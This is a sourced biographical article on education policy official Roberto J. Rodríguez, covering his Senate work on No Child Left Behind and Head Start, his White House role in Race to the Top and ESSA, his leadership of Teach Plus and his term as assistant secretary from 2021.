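# Roberto J. Rodríguez: career in US education policy, from Senate education counsel to Assistant Secretary

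## Early career and Senate work for Edward Kennedy, to 2009

Roberto J. Rodríguez is an American education policy specialist who spent some two decades in the federal government, first as a Senate aide, then as a White House adviser and last as an assistant secretary of education. Between the White House and the Education Department he ran a national organization for teachers. His main posts were:

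- Until about 2001: Senior Education Specialist at the National Council of La Raza, a Latino civil rights organization that now goes by the name UnidosUS
- About 2001 to 2009: education aide to Senator Edward M. Kennedy, Democrat of Massachusetts, on the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (the HELP Committee), which writes federal education law
- 2009 to 2017: special assistant, later deputy assistant, to President Barack Obama for education
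- 2017 to 2021: president and chief executive of Teach Plus, which trains teachers to take part in policy
- 2021 to 2025: assistant secretary at the U.S. Department of Education, in charge of its Office of Planning, Evaluation and Policy Development (the policy office)

Ujifusa (2021), in *Biden Taps Ex-Obama Aide Roberto Rodriguez for Key Education Department Job*, traced Rodríguez's career from La Raza to Teach Plus when President Joe Biden chose him for assistant secretary. For much of that time, Rodríguez worked on laws that carry other people's names, so it is unclear how much he contributed. His employers' biographies give him generous credit, while the debates and press reports of the time give him less, though the amount varies a good deal from law to law.

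### Grand Rapids, Harvard and La Raza

Rodríguez grew up in Grand Rapids, Michigan, where both his parents worked in education and his father served on the school board. According to Grand Rapids Public Schools, he graduated in 1993 from City, one of the district's schools. The biography the U.S. Department of Education published on his nomination lists a bachelor's degree from the University of Michigan and a master's degree in education from Harvard.

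His first job in Washington was at La Raza, where he analyzed federal and state school reforms and worked on community education programs, according to the National Assessment Governing Board's *Roberto Rodriguez*, a biography from his White House years. The biography gives no dates for the job. In his *Opening Statement of Roberto Rodriguez* (2021), delivered to the HELP Committee as a nominee, he said that early in his career he had led a coalition of over 20 organizations that wrote policy recommendations and advocated in Washington for Latino students and students still learning English. He did not name the coalition. It may have been the Hispanic Education Coalition, which had a similar purpose and had 25 member groups when Education Week (2007) profiled one of its leaders, but this is a guess.

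### Inside Kennedy's education office

States and local districts run American public schools, and the federal government influences them mainly by offering money with conditions attached. Its main fund for schools, Title I of the Elementary and Secondary Education Act of 1965, supports schools with many poor children. Congress took the same approach in 1994 with Goals 2000, a program of roughly $400 million that paid states to write academic standards. Utah and Virginia held out for a long time before taking the money. Danica Petroshius, who ran Kennedy's education office and hired Rodríguez, told that story in a 2008 interview for the Miller Center, a research institute at the University of Virginia. She also described in some detail how the office worked.

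A committee aide drafts bills, counts votes, meets interest groups and negotiates wording with other members' aides, but the senator makes the decisions. Early in Petroshius's time with the committee, she and its staff director disagreed about whether Kennedy should lead a filibuster against private-school vouchers in the District of Columbia. After both made their case to him, Kennedy had her prove her vote count, which came to 38 certain supporters and six possible ones. He then went to the Senate floor to lead the fight.

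Kennedy supervised his aides more closely on some bills than on others. He was content with an occasional memo and a meeting every couple of weeks on a disabilities law in the 1990s, but he called Petroshius every day for a year about No Child Left Behind. An aide could therefore shape a great deal of text, particularly when Kennedy was less involved, but didn't have the final say.

Rodríguez's rank in Kennedy's office is hard to determine because biographies give him different titles. In 2021 he described himself as Kennedy's "education counsel." The Governing Board biography uses "Chief Education Counsel," and Teach Plus called him "principal education advisor" when announcing his appointment there. Grand Rapids Public Schools lists him as Senior Education Advisor and later Chief Counsel. None of these sources dates the change. The Governing Board biography links the higher title to Kennedy's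 chairmanship of the committee, which suggests he held it in 2007 or after. Kennedy's previous term as chairman ended in January 2003, when Rodríguez was still fairly new.

Rodríguez's title of "counsel" seems to have marked seniority in policy work, though the word usually means a lawyer. His official biographies list the master's degree in education and no law degree, and Petroshius said that on Capitol Hill "the title means something different in every office."

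### No Child Left Behind

The first and most consequential law Rodríguez worked on in the Senate was the No Child Left Behind Act, which rewrote the 1965 act and passed Congress in December 2001. Petroshius explained that under the old rules, states tested students once in each of three grade spans. A school with one strong third-grade teacher could appear to be doing well while its fourth and fifth graders learned little, and a schoolwide average could hide that its Black or Hispanic students were far behind.

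The Alliance for Excellent Education's *Congress Passes Landmark Education Bill* (2001) reported that month that the new law required state tests every year in grades three through eight. States also had to test students once in high school. The tests that counted toward a school's targets covered reading and mathematics. States had to publish the results separately for racial and ethnic groups, poor students, students with disabilities and students learning English. Each state wrote its own tests, decided what score counted as "proficient," and set targets that rose until every student was supposed to reach that score by the 2013–14 school year. Meeting the year's target was called "adequate yearly progress" in the law.

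A hypothetical example shows how strict this was. Suppose a state's target for the year is 60% proficient in reading. A school reaches 70% overall, but only 45% of its students with disabilities are proficient, up from 40%. Section 1111 of the act required every group large enough to count to reach the target, so the school falls short despite its overall result.

The same section contained an exception called the "safe harbor." A school could still pass if the share of the lagging group that was not proficient fell by at least a tenth from the year before and the group made progress on another measure, such as graduation rates in high schools. In the invented school, 60% of students with disabilities fell short last year. A tenth of 60 is 6, so at most 54% may fall short this year. The actual figure is 55%, so the school fails and receives the same verdict as a school where every group failed.

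Schools that took Title I money faced increasingly serious consequences if they kept missing their targets. After two years in a row, students could transfer to another public school, and the district had to pay for transport. The next step was tutoring from outside providers, which Senator Trent Lott, the Republican leader, valued at roughly $500 to $1,000 per child. If a school still missed its targets, it could lose its staff, become a charter school or come under state control. Congress chose not to withhold Title I money as a penalty because, as Petroshius put it, nobody could stomach taking services away from poor children. Much of the pressure came from publicity, because schools did not want newspapers to report that they were failing.

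The Congressional Record (2001) contains evidence from the time that Rodríguez worked on the law. Just before the Senate passed the final text by 87 votes to 10, Senator Jack Reed of Rhode Island thanked five majority-side aides by name, including Rodríguez. It is less certain when he joined Kennedy's staff. Petroshius dated the hiring both to the weeks after the November 2000 election and to the spring of 2001, when Senator James Jeffords of Vermont left the Republican Party and gave Democrats the majority. The bill was already on the Senate floor by then, so Rodríguez was present for the drafting in committee only if the earlier date is right. If he was hired in the spring, he arrived for the final stages and the negotiations with the House, which ran from August to December.

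Danica Petroshius led the Kennedy staff that Rodríguez joined. On the Senate floor that June, a colleague of Kennedy's thanked his professional staff, "led by Danica" (Congressional Record, 2001). The central ideas of No Child Left Behind also predated Rodríguez's arrival. Petroshius traced its accountability rules to civil rights groups and to bills that Senators Jeff Bingaman and Joseph Lieberman had introduced during Bill Clinton's presidency. Grand Rapids Public Schools credits Rodríguez with leading the bipartisan efforts behind the law, which is hard to reconcile with this evidence. The description in his Governing Board biography, that he worked on the law's development, is consistent with it.

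Critics mainly complained that the law measured schools without funding the improvement it required. Senator Paul Wellstone of Minnesota argued before the final vote that annual tests do not provide more teachers, more books or smaller classes, and that teaching to multiple-choice tests had turned lessons into drill. Jeffords, who had never voted against an education bill in more than 25 years in Congress, voted against this one. He pointed out that Congress had committed in 1975 to paying up to 40% of the extra cost of educating children with disabilities, but was paying 16%. The invented school illustrates his point because it fails on the results of students with disabilities, whose education Congress had promised to help fund.

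Klein (2007), in *On Senate Panel, a Different Dynamic for NCLB Renewal*, reported that some educators still blamed the tests for too much drilling.

Defenders replied that problems in schools can't be fixed if schools can hide them. Kennedy told the Senate in 2001 that parents would now learn how every group of children in a school was doing, along with its graduation rates and its teachers' qualifications. By 2008, Petroshius said that the figures had proved what many had long suspected about unequal schooling, and that principals were using them to get money and changes from their school boards. She blamed the law's bad reputation largely on President George W. Bush's administration, which she said had changed rules midway and never provided adequate funds.

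Kennedy moved some way toward the law's critics. In early 2008 he wrote in *We must work together to fix ‘No Child Left Behind’* that struggling schools could do only so much on a "tin-cup budget," the same image Wellstone had used against the bill. The defense of the law is strongest on publishing results by group, which Jeffords also supported. It is weaker on the targets, because states had to meet them but also decided what "proficient" meant. Petroshius conceded that the word could mean totally different things in two states.

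Rodríguez appears in the press as a spokesman for the attempt to repair the No Child Left Behind Act (NCLB). Asked at a conference in October 2007 whether Congress would renew the law before the next election, he replied, "The answer is a resounding yes," according to Education Week's *Hills Staffers Drop Hints on NCLB’s Future* (2007). He also hinted that the Senate wanted to push states to tie their standards to readiness for college and work.

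The forecast was wrong. Klein had listed the obstacles two weeks earlier: a House draft had met a hostile reception, some senators on the committee wanted to keep the core of the law intact, and three of the committee's Democrats were running for president. By May 2008 Petroshius saw no chance of renewal that year, and the law stayed in force until the Every Student Succeeds Act replaced it in 2015.

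### Disabilities, Head Start and higher education

The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act gives children with disabilities a right to suitable public schooling and gives their parents a way to enforce it. The 2004 revision applied some ideas from No Child Left Behind to the act. Bush (2004), in *Statement on Congressional Passage of the Individuals With Disabilities Education Improvement Act*, listed accountability for results, parental involvement, more flexibility and less paperwork. The revision also let schools identify a learning disability without first finding a wide gap between a child's IQ and achievement.

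The IDEA reauthorization authorized funding to rise from $12.4 billion in fiscal 2005 to $26.1 billion in 2011, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *IDEA Reauthorization Headed to the White House*. These amounts were ceilings, and later spending bills could provide less, so they did not settle the grievance Jeffords had raised.

Teach Plus credits Rodríguez with "marshalling" the bipartisan effort behind this act, and Grand Rapids Public Schools credits him with leading it, but neither describes anything he did. Both may overstate his role. Republicans controlled the Senate in 2004, so Kennedy's aides were negotiating from the minority, and four years later Petroshius named a different aide, Connie Garner, as Kennedy's disability expert.

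His role is much clearer on Head Start, the federal preschool program for poor children. The 2007 act, the program's first renewal since 1998, abolished a national test for four-year-olds that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had found invalid for judging either children or programs. It set a goal for half of Head Start teachers to hold a bachelor's degree by 2013. It also let local programs admit families with incomes up to 130% of the poverty line, as long as the poorest came first, and no longer guaranteed automatic renewal of their grants. Bush had wanted to give Head Start money to the states, but Congress declined.

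The Senate passed the act 95–0. In his closing speech, printed in the Congressional Record's *Improving Head Start for School Readiness Act of 2007* (2007), Kennedy thanked more than 30 aides and singled out Rodríguez and a colleague, David Johns, who he said "have taken the lead on Head Start in my office." He also said Rodríguez had worked on the legislation for several years. Senator Mike Enzi of Wyoming, the committee's senior Republican, thanked Rodríguez as well. Miller (2007), the chairman of the House education committee, also thanked him in *Chairman Miller Floor Statement on Head Start Reauthorization Conference Report*, which named Rodríguez and Johns as Kennedy's aides on the bill.

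Rodríguez did not shape the Head Start bill alone. Enzi noted that Kennedy had agreed to start from a bill that the committee developed under Enzi's chairmanship. Still, the credit Rodríguez received came from a senator addressing the Senate on the day of the vote. Oddly, when Teach Plus announced his appointment ten years later, it listed the 2001 and 2004 laws among his achievements but not Head Start.

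The Higher Education Opportunity Act of 2008 renewed the main law on federal aid to colleges and students. It raised the authorized maximum Pell Grant, the federal grant for students from low-income families, from $5,800 to $8,000 by 2014, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *Congress Extends, Approves Changes to Higher Education Act*. The amount students received still depended on each year's spending bills. The act also created fellowships to bring more women and minority students into graduate study. Barbara Mikulski of Maryland, not Kennedy, brought the final text to the Senate floor.

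Grand Rapids Public Schools credits Rodríguez with leading the passage of this law, as it does for the others. He made a more modest claim at his 2021 hearing, citing the act as the last in a series of laws on which he had "worked to build common ground." That description would fit most of the aides involved, and it doesn't specify which provisions, if any, were his.

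## The Obama White House and Teach Plus, 2009–2021

Rodríguez moved to the White House in early 2009 as special assistant to President Obama for education, working for the Domestic Policy Council, and stayed until the administration ended in January 2017. He was still a special assistant in June 2012 and had become a deputy assistant by early 2016, though later biographies tend to give him the higher title for all eight years.

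A White House education adviser helps the president decide what to propose, gets federal departments to work toward it, and makes the case to Congress and the press. He doesn't need Senate confirmation, as the Education Department's assistant secretaries do, and he runs no programs. The department writes the rules for federal grants, chooses the winners and pays out the money. Rodríguez told the Senate in 2021 that his work on the council had included "crafting interagency efforts to improve outcomes for youth and adults." Such work can matter a great deal but leave little evidence of who did what.

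In early 2009, a commentator at the Fordham Institute, an education think tank, wrote that a president's staff "can wield enormous power," but couldn't say how Rodríguez would use it, because his years with Kennedy had left him without a "paper trail of his own." The commentator assumed that Rodríguez shared Kennedy's support for holding schools accountable, but was less sure of his views on charter schools, which run independently on public money, or of how hard he would push the teachers' unions.

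Carmel Martin was the department's assistant secretary in charge of the policy office, the job Rodríguez would take 12 years later. *In the Game* (Toch, 2011) described Martin and Rodríguez as longtime colleagues who had both worked for Kennedy on the HELP Committee, and called Martin the committee's former top education policy person. That description of Martin casts some doubt on the Governing Board biography's claim that Rodríguez managed the Democrats' education agenda on the committee.

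### Race to the Top

The administration's best-known school program grew out of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, the economic stimulus of February 2009. The act included about $100 billion for education, much of it to prevent layoffs, and set aside $4.35 billion for a contest among states. Klein (2012) reported in *Obama Uses Aid, Executive Muscle to Drive Education Agenda* that, according to White House officials, Obama had personally urged lawmakers to create the contest. Representative George Miller, then chair of the House education committee, played a major role in drafting the wording.

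Congress named a few broad priorities and left the department to choose which policies to reward and how many points each would earn. Ujifusa credited Martin with overseeing the contest's development. He wrote more generally that Rodríguez played a major role in developing and advocating Obama's school policies.

The U.S. Department of Education's *Race to the Top Program Executive Summary* (2009) set out a scale of 500 points:

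| What reviewers scored | Points |
|---|---|
| The state's overall agenda, capacity and past results | 125 |
| Common standards and tests | 70 |
| Data systems | 47 |
| Teachers and principals | 138 |
| Turning around the lowest-achieving schools | 50 |
| School funding, charter schools and other conditions | 55 |
| Emphasis on science, technology, engineering and math | 15 |

The *Race to the Top Points System* (2010) assigned 260 of these points to what states had already done and 240 to their plans. A state could therefore raise its score by changing its laws before it applied. Common standards were worth 40 points, and in the second round half of those depended on adopting the standards in 2010, preferably by August 2. Another 40 points rewarded good conditions for charter schools and other innovative schools. A state that legally barred using student results to evaluate teachers could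 not compete.

Many states changed their laws. Colorado passed a far-reaching law on teacher evaluation, and California removed a ban on a data system that could link students' results to their teachers. California never won a grant but kept its new laws. Illinois overhauled its evaluations before its first application, which lost. It then adopted more of the favored policies, lost again, and won a smaller grant in the third round.

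Forty states and the District of Columbia applied in the first round, and two won. Tennessee received about $500 million, a tenth of its annual school budget, and Delaware received about $120 million. Ten more applicants won in the second round in August 2010. Grants in the first two rounds ranged from $75 million to $700 million. In a third round in December 2011, seven runners-up received grants of $17 million to $43 million.

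Rodríguez defended the program in Klein's article, which Education Week published in June 2012. He said that Obama had "embraced reform from day one" and pointed to the Common Core, a set of shared standards in English and math that 46 states and the District had adopted. He called it a "state-led effort" but said that the White House would "take credit for helping to accelerate the adoption of these standards." The program's scoring scale supports his claim that the White House sped up adoption, since states desperate for money could earn 40 points for common standards. It also explains why many Republicans doubted that the effort was state-led.

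Representative John Kline of Minnesota, the Republican who had succeeded Miller as chairman, told Klein that the administration had "overreached" and given one person, Education Secretary Arne Duncan, too much power. Some Democrats disliked the program's support for charter schools, and the unions objected to judging teachers partly by their students' scores. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, said that states had received a "relatively small chunk of change" for work they weren't ready to do. By then nearly every winning state was behind on its promises.

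Civil rights groups objected that a contest leaves children in the losing states with less. Education Week (2010) reported that Obama responded to the National Urban League in July 2010 that the status quo wasn't working for Black, Hispanic and Native American children.

Rodríguez based his defense on what states had adopted, which was about all anyone could measure in 2012. Paul Manna, a political scientist at the College of William and Mary, cautioned in the same article that nobody yet knew whether teaching had improved.

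Later research supports Rodríguez on policy adoption. Education Next's *Results of President Obama’s Race to the Top* tracked whether states enacted the kinds of policies the contest rewarded. On average, states enacted about 10% of them between 2001 and 2008, and 68% between 2009 and 2014. By 2014 the winners had adopted 88%, losing applicants 68%, and the four states that never applied 56%. One of those four, Alaska, began basing 20% of a teacher's evaluation on test data, and its governor defended the rule by citing what other states had done. In a 2014 survey, about a third of state legislators said Race to the Top had a "massive" or "big" impact on education policy in their state.

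The department's own evaluation, *Race to the Top* (Dragoset, Thomas and colleagues, 2016), was more cautious, finding it unclear whether the grants had influenced state policies. It drew on interviews with officials in every state in 2013. States that won in the first two rounds reported using 37% of the promoted practices for certifying and evaluating teachers and principals, against 20% in states without grants. But the winners also reported being ahead in 2007–08, before the contest existed, so the grants may have gone to states that were already adopting such practices.

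The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Dragoset and colleagues compared winners with other states. If the contest also pushed losing applicants and states that never applied to change their laws, that comparison would miss much of its effect. The Education Next study looked at change over time, which captures the general surge but can't rule out that states were ready to act anyway. The surge was so large that the contest probably had some effect on what states enacted.

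There is much less evidence that students benefited. Dragoset and colleagues found that test-score trends were consistent with a positive effect, a negative one or none. *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) provides more definite evidence on one part of the program, teacher evaluation. Race to the Top and later federal waivers prompted 44 states and the District of Columbia to introduce new teacher evaluations between 2009 and 2017. Because states started at different times, the researchers could compare those that had made the change with those that hadn't yet.

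The new evaluations fell in the area to which the contest gave the most points, but on average they had no discernible effect on achievement. The estimates rule out an average gain in math of 0.015 standard deviations or more, and a gain of that size would move a student only from the 50th percentile to roughly the 50.6th. A few districts and states did seem to raise achievement through evaluation. Nationally, though, fewer than 1% of teachers received an unsatisfactory rating, and schools rarely dismissed anyone for poor performance. Bleiberg and colleagues estimate that the evaluation systems cost about $2 billion a year.

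### The Every Student Succeeds Act

Congress eventually took back much of the power that the administration had used to push these changes. No Child Left Behind was long overdue for renewal, and its 2014 proficiency deadline was approaching. In March 2010 the administration published a blueprint for a new law that would have kept annual tests but judged schools by how much students learned over a year and concentrated on the weakest schools. In 2011 it warned that No Child Left Behind would label about 80% of public schools as failing that summer.

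According to Toch, Rodríguez and Martin were the officials working with Bethany Little, the top education aide on the HELP Committee, on a bill in 2011. That effort failed, and in September the administration set out terms for waivers instead. States could be exempted from parts of the law, including its yearly targets, if they adopted new standards and teacher evaluations and intervened in their worst schools.

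The waivers were popular with states but unpopular in Congress. Senator Lamar Alexander, a Tennessee Republican and former education secretary, said they made Duncan "the chairman of a national school board." Some civil rights groups worried that many waivers put less weight on the results of particular groups of students, such as English learners. A lobbyist for La Raza, Rodríguez's former employer, said the federal government should tighten the rules again if states misused their freedom.

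By 2015 both parties wanted a new law. Republicans wanted to shrink the federal role, while the White House and most leading Democrats wanted to replace rigid rules but keep annual tests, separate results for each group and a duty to act on failing schools. Edwards (2015) observed that the parties had almost completely swapped positions on accountability since Bush's time. The unions, normally Democratic allies, were closer to the Republicans on how often to test and how to rate schools.

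Politico's *How Congress finally killed No Child Left Behind* (2015) described the negotiations. Alexander, by then chairman of the HELP Committee, started with a Republican draft, but Senator Patty Murray of Washington persuaded him to write a bill with her. Alexander also asked Obama, on Air Force One, not to threaten a veto while the senators worked, and said that Obama agreed. The hardest question was what to do about failing schools. Representative Bobby Scott of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the House committee, proposed that federal law require states to step in under certain conditions, for example at high schools where few students graduate, while leaving them wide freedom in rating schools and choosing remedies.

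In the final bargaining, Murray won a preschool program, although the Department of Health and Human Services would run it. Republicans won limits on the education secretary, and Democrats ensured that the Education Department could still enforce the law. The House passed the bill 359–64 and the Senate 85–12, and Obama signed it on December 10, 2015.

The Every Student Succeeds Act kept annual testing and the publication of results by student group, but dropped the demand for universal proficiency and the fixed series of penalties. States could now decide how heavily to count low scores among one group, such as students with disabilities, in a school that did well overall. Ravitch (2015), a historian and longtime critic of test-based policy, noted that Washington would no longer require states to evaluate teachers by test scores, but she objected that annual testing had survived. The law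 also barred the federal government from making particular standards a condition of funding. Howell (2015), in *Congress approves rewrite of No Child Left Behind, returns control to states*, reported that this provision was aimed directly at the Common Core, whose spread Rodríguez had claimed as an achievement three years earlier.

How much Rodríguez contributed to the law is unclear. Georgetown University's profile *Roberto J. Rodriguez* calls him "a key architect" of it, and Teach Plus wrote in 2017 that his support for higher standards and for teachers "ultimately led to" its passage. But the four "key architects in Congress" Klein interviewed in 2016 were Alexander, Murray, Kline and Scott. Politico focused on the same four and mentioned that late calls had woken senior administration officials, but did not name Rodríguez. He had been the White House's education point person for eight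 years, so he very likely helped set the law's terms, but none of these accounts ties a specific provision to him.

### Preschool and college aid

His White House work also covered preschool and college. In December 2011 nine states won shares of a $500 million Race to the Top for early learning. The administration also made weak Head Start providers compete again for their grants, a change that followed from the 2007 act Rodríguez had worked on in the Senate. Steven Barnett, a preschool researcher at Rutgers University, called the Head Start change "historic" but questioned how the department had judged the Race to the Top contest, since winners such as California and Ohio had cut their own spending on young children. In an online discussion in early 2016, published by the White House as *Talking Education Policy with Dallas-Fort Worth Teachers*, Rodríguez said that more than 35 states had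 raised preschool funding since 2013, by over $1.5 billion in all. The maximum Pell Grant rose from $4,731 in 2008–09 to $5,815 in 2016–17, helped by a 2010 law that ended federal subsidies to private student lenders. The same law provided $2 billion for job training, mainly at community colleges. Introducing Rodríguez at his 2021 confirmation hearing, which appears in the Senate HELP Committee's *Nominations of Catherine Lhamon, Elizabeth Brown, and Roberto Rodriguez* (2023), Murray, who supported his nomination, credited him with work on Pell Grants, student loans and community colleges but didn't say what he had done on any of them.

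### Teach Plus

The same 2016 discussion, with a Facebook group of more than 9,000 educators, shows how Rodríguez talked to teachers by the end of the administration. "Teachers should never be judged solely on test scores," he wrote, adding that the administration was trying to "reset that dialogue." His tone was gentler than in 2012, though the administration had always wanted scores to be only one part of an evaluation. He also urged the teachers to speak up as their states put the new law into effect.

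His next job was to help teachers do that. On September 5, 2017, he took over Teach Plus, a nonprofit that Celine Coggins and Monique Burns Thompson had founded in Boston ten years earlier. He already had allies there. George Miller sat on its board, and a former Miller aide, then a vice president of Teach Plus, had defended the new teacher evaluations alongside Rodríguez in the 2012 article.

Teach Plus ran two main kinds of program when Rodríguez arrived. For its Teaching Policy Fellowships, it selected teachers it considered highly effective, taught them to take part in policy debates, and had them advocate changes that would help their students and their profession. Its teacher-led training prepared strong teachers in schools and districts to coach their colleagues. The fellowships operated in nine regions, including California, Illinois and Texas. The training ran in three of the fellowship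 states and in Tennessee.

Teach Plus's best-documented campaign predates Rodríguez. While Congress was negotiating the Every Student Succeeds Act in 2015, Teach Plus members lobbied to keep annual state tests, as Ujifusa recalled when Biden nominated Rodríguez. The law kept the tests, but it's hard to say how much the teachers' lobbying mattered, because the White House, civil rights organizations and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wanted to keep them. The teachers' position set them apart from the national unions, which wanted less testing. In its announcements about Rodríguez's years, Teach Plus describes growth and praises his attention to teachers, but doesn't name a law or policy that its fellows won.

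Teach Plus grew modestly, with policy and training programs in 12 states by 2021, compared with the ten named in its 2017 announcement. It had expanded to Pennsylvania, Mississippi, Michigan and Arkansas at some point, and gave part of the credit to Lindsay Sobel, the vice president who became interim chief executive while Rodríguez awaited confirmation. In 2017 the group's stated mission was to empower "excellent, experienced" teachers, and by 2021 it had added "diverse" to that description.

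Teach Plus's membership figures were more than 26,000 teachers in 2017 and more than 15,000 educators in 2021, but it defined neither number, and they probably count different things. The 2017 announcement gave the size to which the network had grown since 2007, which reads like a running total. The 2021 statement gave its figure while describing Rodríguez's four years in charge, so it may cover only the people Teach Plus's programs reached in that time. The two figures therefore can't show whether the network grew or shrank under him. Rodríguez told senators that he himself had worked with "hundreds of exceptional educators."

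## Assistant secretary and after, 2021–2026

President Biden announced on April 28, 2021, that he would nominate Rodríguez to run the policy office (*President Biden Announces 16 Key Administration Nominations*, 2021). The HELP Committee received the formal nomination the next day. It held his confirmation hearing on July 13, together with those of Catherine Lhamon, the nominee to lead the department's civil rights office, and Lisa Brown, the nominee for general counsel.

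### The hearing and the vote

George Miller, by then out of Congress, introduced Rodríguez by video. He told the senators that Rodríguez, as a Senate aide, had brought Miller, Kennedy, Senator Judd Gregg and Representative John Boehner together to reach agreement on No Child Left Behind. Miller knew the talks firsthand, but he was recommending a friend 20 years later, and Rodríguez had been a newcomer on Danica Petroshius's staff during the talks. Rodríguez may well have helped to keep the negotiators talking, but it's hard to believe that he brought them together.

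The committee's senior Republican, Richard Burr of North Carolina, announced his support for Rodríguez in the first minute of his opening statement. He spent most of the rest on Lhamon, whose earlier term in the job she was nominated for had angered Republicans over campus sexual assault rules. According to the Senate HELP Committee transcript, Senator Patty Murray, who chaired the hearing, entered more than 20 letters for Lhamon, from nearly 230 organizations, and one for Rodríguez.

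In his own statement, he made four commitments that could later be checked, at least roughly. He said that policy should "emerge from robust evidence" and that he wanted to connect teachers' expertise to policymaking, as he had at Teach Plus. He promised to use data openly and in ways families and educators could act on. He also promised "accountability for meeting the requirements set forth by Congress" in the American Rescue Plan, the pandemic relief law of March 2021.

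Senator Murray asked how Rodríguez would help schools spend the relief money well, and he mainly listed needs, including safe reopening, internet access and students' mental health. Senator Tina Smith of Minnesota asked about programs that let high school students take college courses for credit. Rodríguez said students of color and students in high-poverty schools were much less likely to have access to these programs, and that he would study the data and give districts more guidance.

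Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico brought up the outdated classrooms and poor broadband at Hispanic-serving institutions, the colleges where at least a quarter of undergraduates are Hispanic. Rodríguez agreed that the institutions needed more money specifically for infrastructure but didn't name a sum.

He was most specific when Luján asked about recruiting and keeping a more diverse teaching force. He said that people of color made up more than half of public school students but fewer than 20% of teachers. He argued that recruitment alone would not close the gap, because teachers of color face an "invisible tax" in their careers and need better-trained principals and more chances to lead in order to stay. He added that Biden's budget gave high priority to preparing teachers of color.

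Guidance, which is published federal advice that does not bind schools, states or companies, came up repeatedly that morning. Burr accused Lhamon of treating it as binding, and Susan Collins of Maine asked whether Lhamon would again use it in place of formal rules. Rodríguez offered guidance twice, on college courses in high school and on carrying out the Every Student Succeeds Act, and nobody objected. This seems to be because Lhamon's office could threaten a college's federal funds, while his would mostly give advice.

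The Senate then took 12 weeks to vote on the nomination. On September 21, All4Ed (2021), formerly the Alliance for Excellent Education, wrote to Senate leaders urging swift confirmation. Rodríguez had served on the group's governing board. The group credited him with expanding preschool enrollment, redesigning high schools, promoting science and math, and enlarging Pell Grants. The department's biography of him lists the same four achievements in the same order, so the letter adds little independent evidence.

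The Senate confirmed Rodríguez on October 6, 2021. Senator Bob Casey of Pennsylvania asked for unanimous consent to vote without debate on three Education Department nominees together: Rodríguez, Brown and Gwen Graham, the nominee for congressional affairs. No senator objected, and the Senate confirmed them "en bloc" without a roll call, so there is no vote count (Congressional Record, 2021). *Senate Confirms Catherine Lhamon to Civil Rights Post* (Ujifusa, 2021) reported that Lhamon's confirmation two weeks later took Vice President Kamala Harris's deciding vote.

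### What the policy office did

In the U.S. Department of Education's *Secretary Cardona Statement on Confirmation of Education Department Officials*, Secretary Miguel Cardona welcomed the vote and said he expected Rodríguez to ensure that the department's actions were "grounded in evidence, in the experience of educators," and in fair treatment of students. Rodríguez had promised the Senate something similar. It is a broad assignment for an office that does no teaching and enforces few laws.

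Rodríguez led the development and review of the department's budget, the duty listed first in his official biography, *Roberto J. Rodríguez, Assistant Secretary for Planning, Evaluation, and Policy Development* (U.S. House of Representatives). That meant weighing what each part of the department wanted against what the White House would accept, and turning the result into a request to Congress. He also advised the secretary on developing, implementing and reviewing policy.

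The office's other large responsibility was data. Its staff set rules for how the department collected and shared information. They also administered the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), the main federal law on the privacy of student records. The office had a smaller part in evaluation than its name implies, because the department's research arm, the Institute of Education Sciences, ran the biggest studies, including the one on Race to the Top.

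The Office of Educational Technology, which published the department's reports on AI, was also part of the policy office. A deputy director, first Kristina Ishmael and later Anil Hurkadli, ran it day to day under Rodríguez's supervision.

### Relief money and the annual budget

Congress had sent schools about $190 billion in pandemic relief, all of it before Rodríguez took office. The largest part, about $122 billion, came from the American Rescue Plan. Section 2001 of that law required districts to spend at least 20% of their share on evidence-based methods of making up lost learning. Section 2004 barred states from cutting their own funding for high-poverty districts more deeply than for others. Districts otherwise had wide freedom in what they bought.

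Republicans thought the department had allowed relief money to be misused. In *Examining the Policies and Priorities of the Department of Education* (Foxx, 2023), Representative Virginia Foxx of North Carolina, who chaired the House education committee, told the department that it had "refused to conduct proper oversight" of the money. She cited California, where relief funds had paid for training in "LGBTQ+ cultural competencies." She also said her committee had requested documents on April 3 and had not yet received a satisfactory answer.

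Foxx's complaint combines two issues. If the department could not show Congress where the money went, that would count against Rodríguez's 2021 promise of accountability. The California example is weaker evidence, because he had promised to hold schools to the requirements Congress wrote, and a district could pay for training that Foxx disliked without breaking any of them. Foxx criticized the department as a whole, and several of its offices shared oversight of the money, so it's unclear how much of any failure was his.

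The annual budget was more clearly his responsibility. For fiscal year 2024, which began in October 2023, the administration asked for $10.8 billion more in discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year. Foxx opposed the increase. In June 2023 Biden and House Republicans settled a dispute over the federal debt limit with the Fiscal Responsibility Act, which capped discretionary spending for two years.

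Congress did not grant the increase. It finished the 2024 budget in March 2024, almost halfway through the fiscal year, and gave the department about $79.1 billion, roughly what it already had. For fiscal 2025, the administration requested $79.6 billion, an increase of $500 million, or 0.63% (Hiestand, 2024, *Hearing Summary*). That increase was more than 95% smaller than the one it had sought a year earlier.

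Cardona, not Rodríguez, defended that request before a House appropriations subcommittee on April 10, 2024. Some of the most heated exchanges concerned a proposed rule on sex discrimination. Congress never passed a regular education budget for the year the request covered. In March 2025, after Rodríguez had left, it extended funding at about the 2024 level.

These figures show that the policy office had little room for new programs. Any new program for teachers or high schools had to compete for a share of half a billion dollars, spread over a department that spends nearly $80 billion a year, or take money from an existing program. The figures are a poor measure of how well the office did its work, because officials well above it negotiated the caps.

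### The House subpoena

On March 29, 2023, Rodríguez testified before a House Judiciary subcommittee about whether the department was handing over documents quickly enough. This was his longest public questioning as assistant secretary, and it was unrelated to his own work.

The dispute began in the fall of 2021, when the National School Boards Association wrote to Biden about threats against school officials. On October 4, Attorney General Merrick Garland issued a memo telling federal law enforcement to "open dedicated lines of communication for threat reporting," according to News From The States' *DOJ memo on threats to local school boards lambasted by Republicans*. Republicans said the memo had discouraged parents from speaking at school board meetings. After they won the House, Jim Jordan of Ohio, the new Judiciary chairman, asked the Education Department about the letter, the memo and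 an appointment to the National Assessment Governing Board, which oversees national tests.

Jordan wrote to the department on January 17, 2023. The department replied on February 2 that it was ready to cooperate, and Jordan issued a subpoena the next day. Graham testified for the department on March 9. When the subcommittee called the department back less than three weeks later, she couldn't attend, so Rodríguez went instead.

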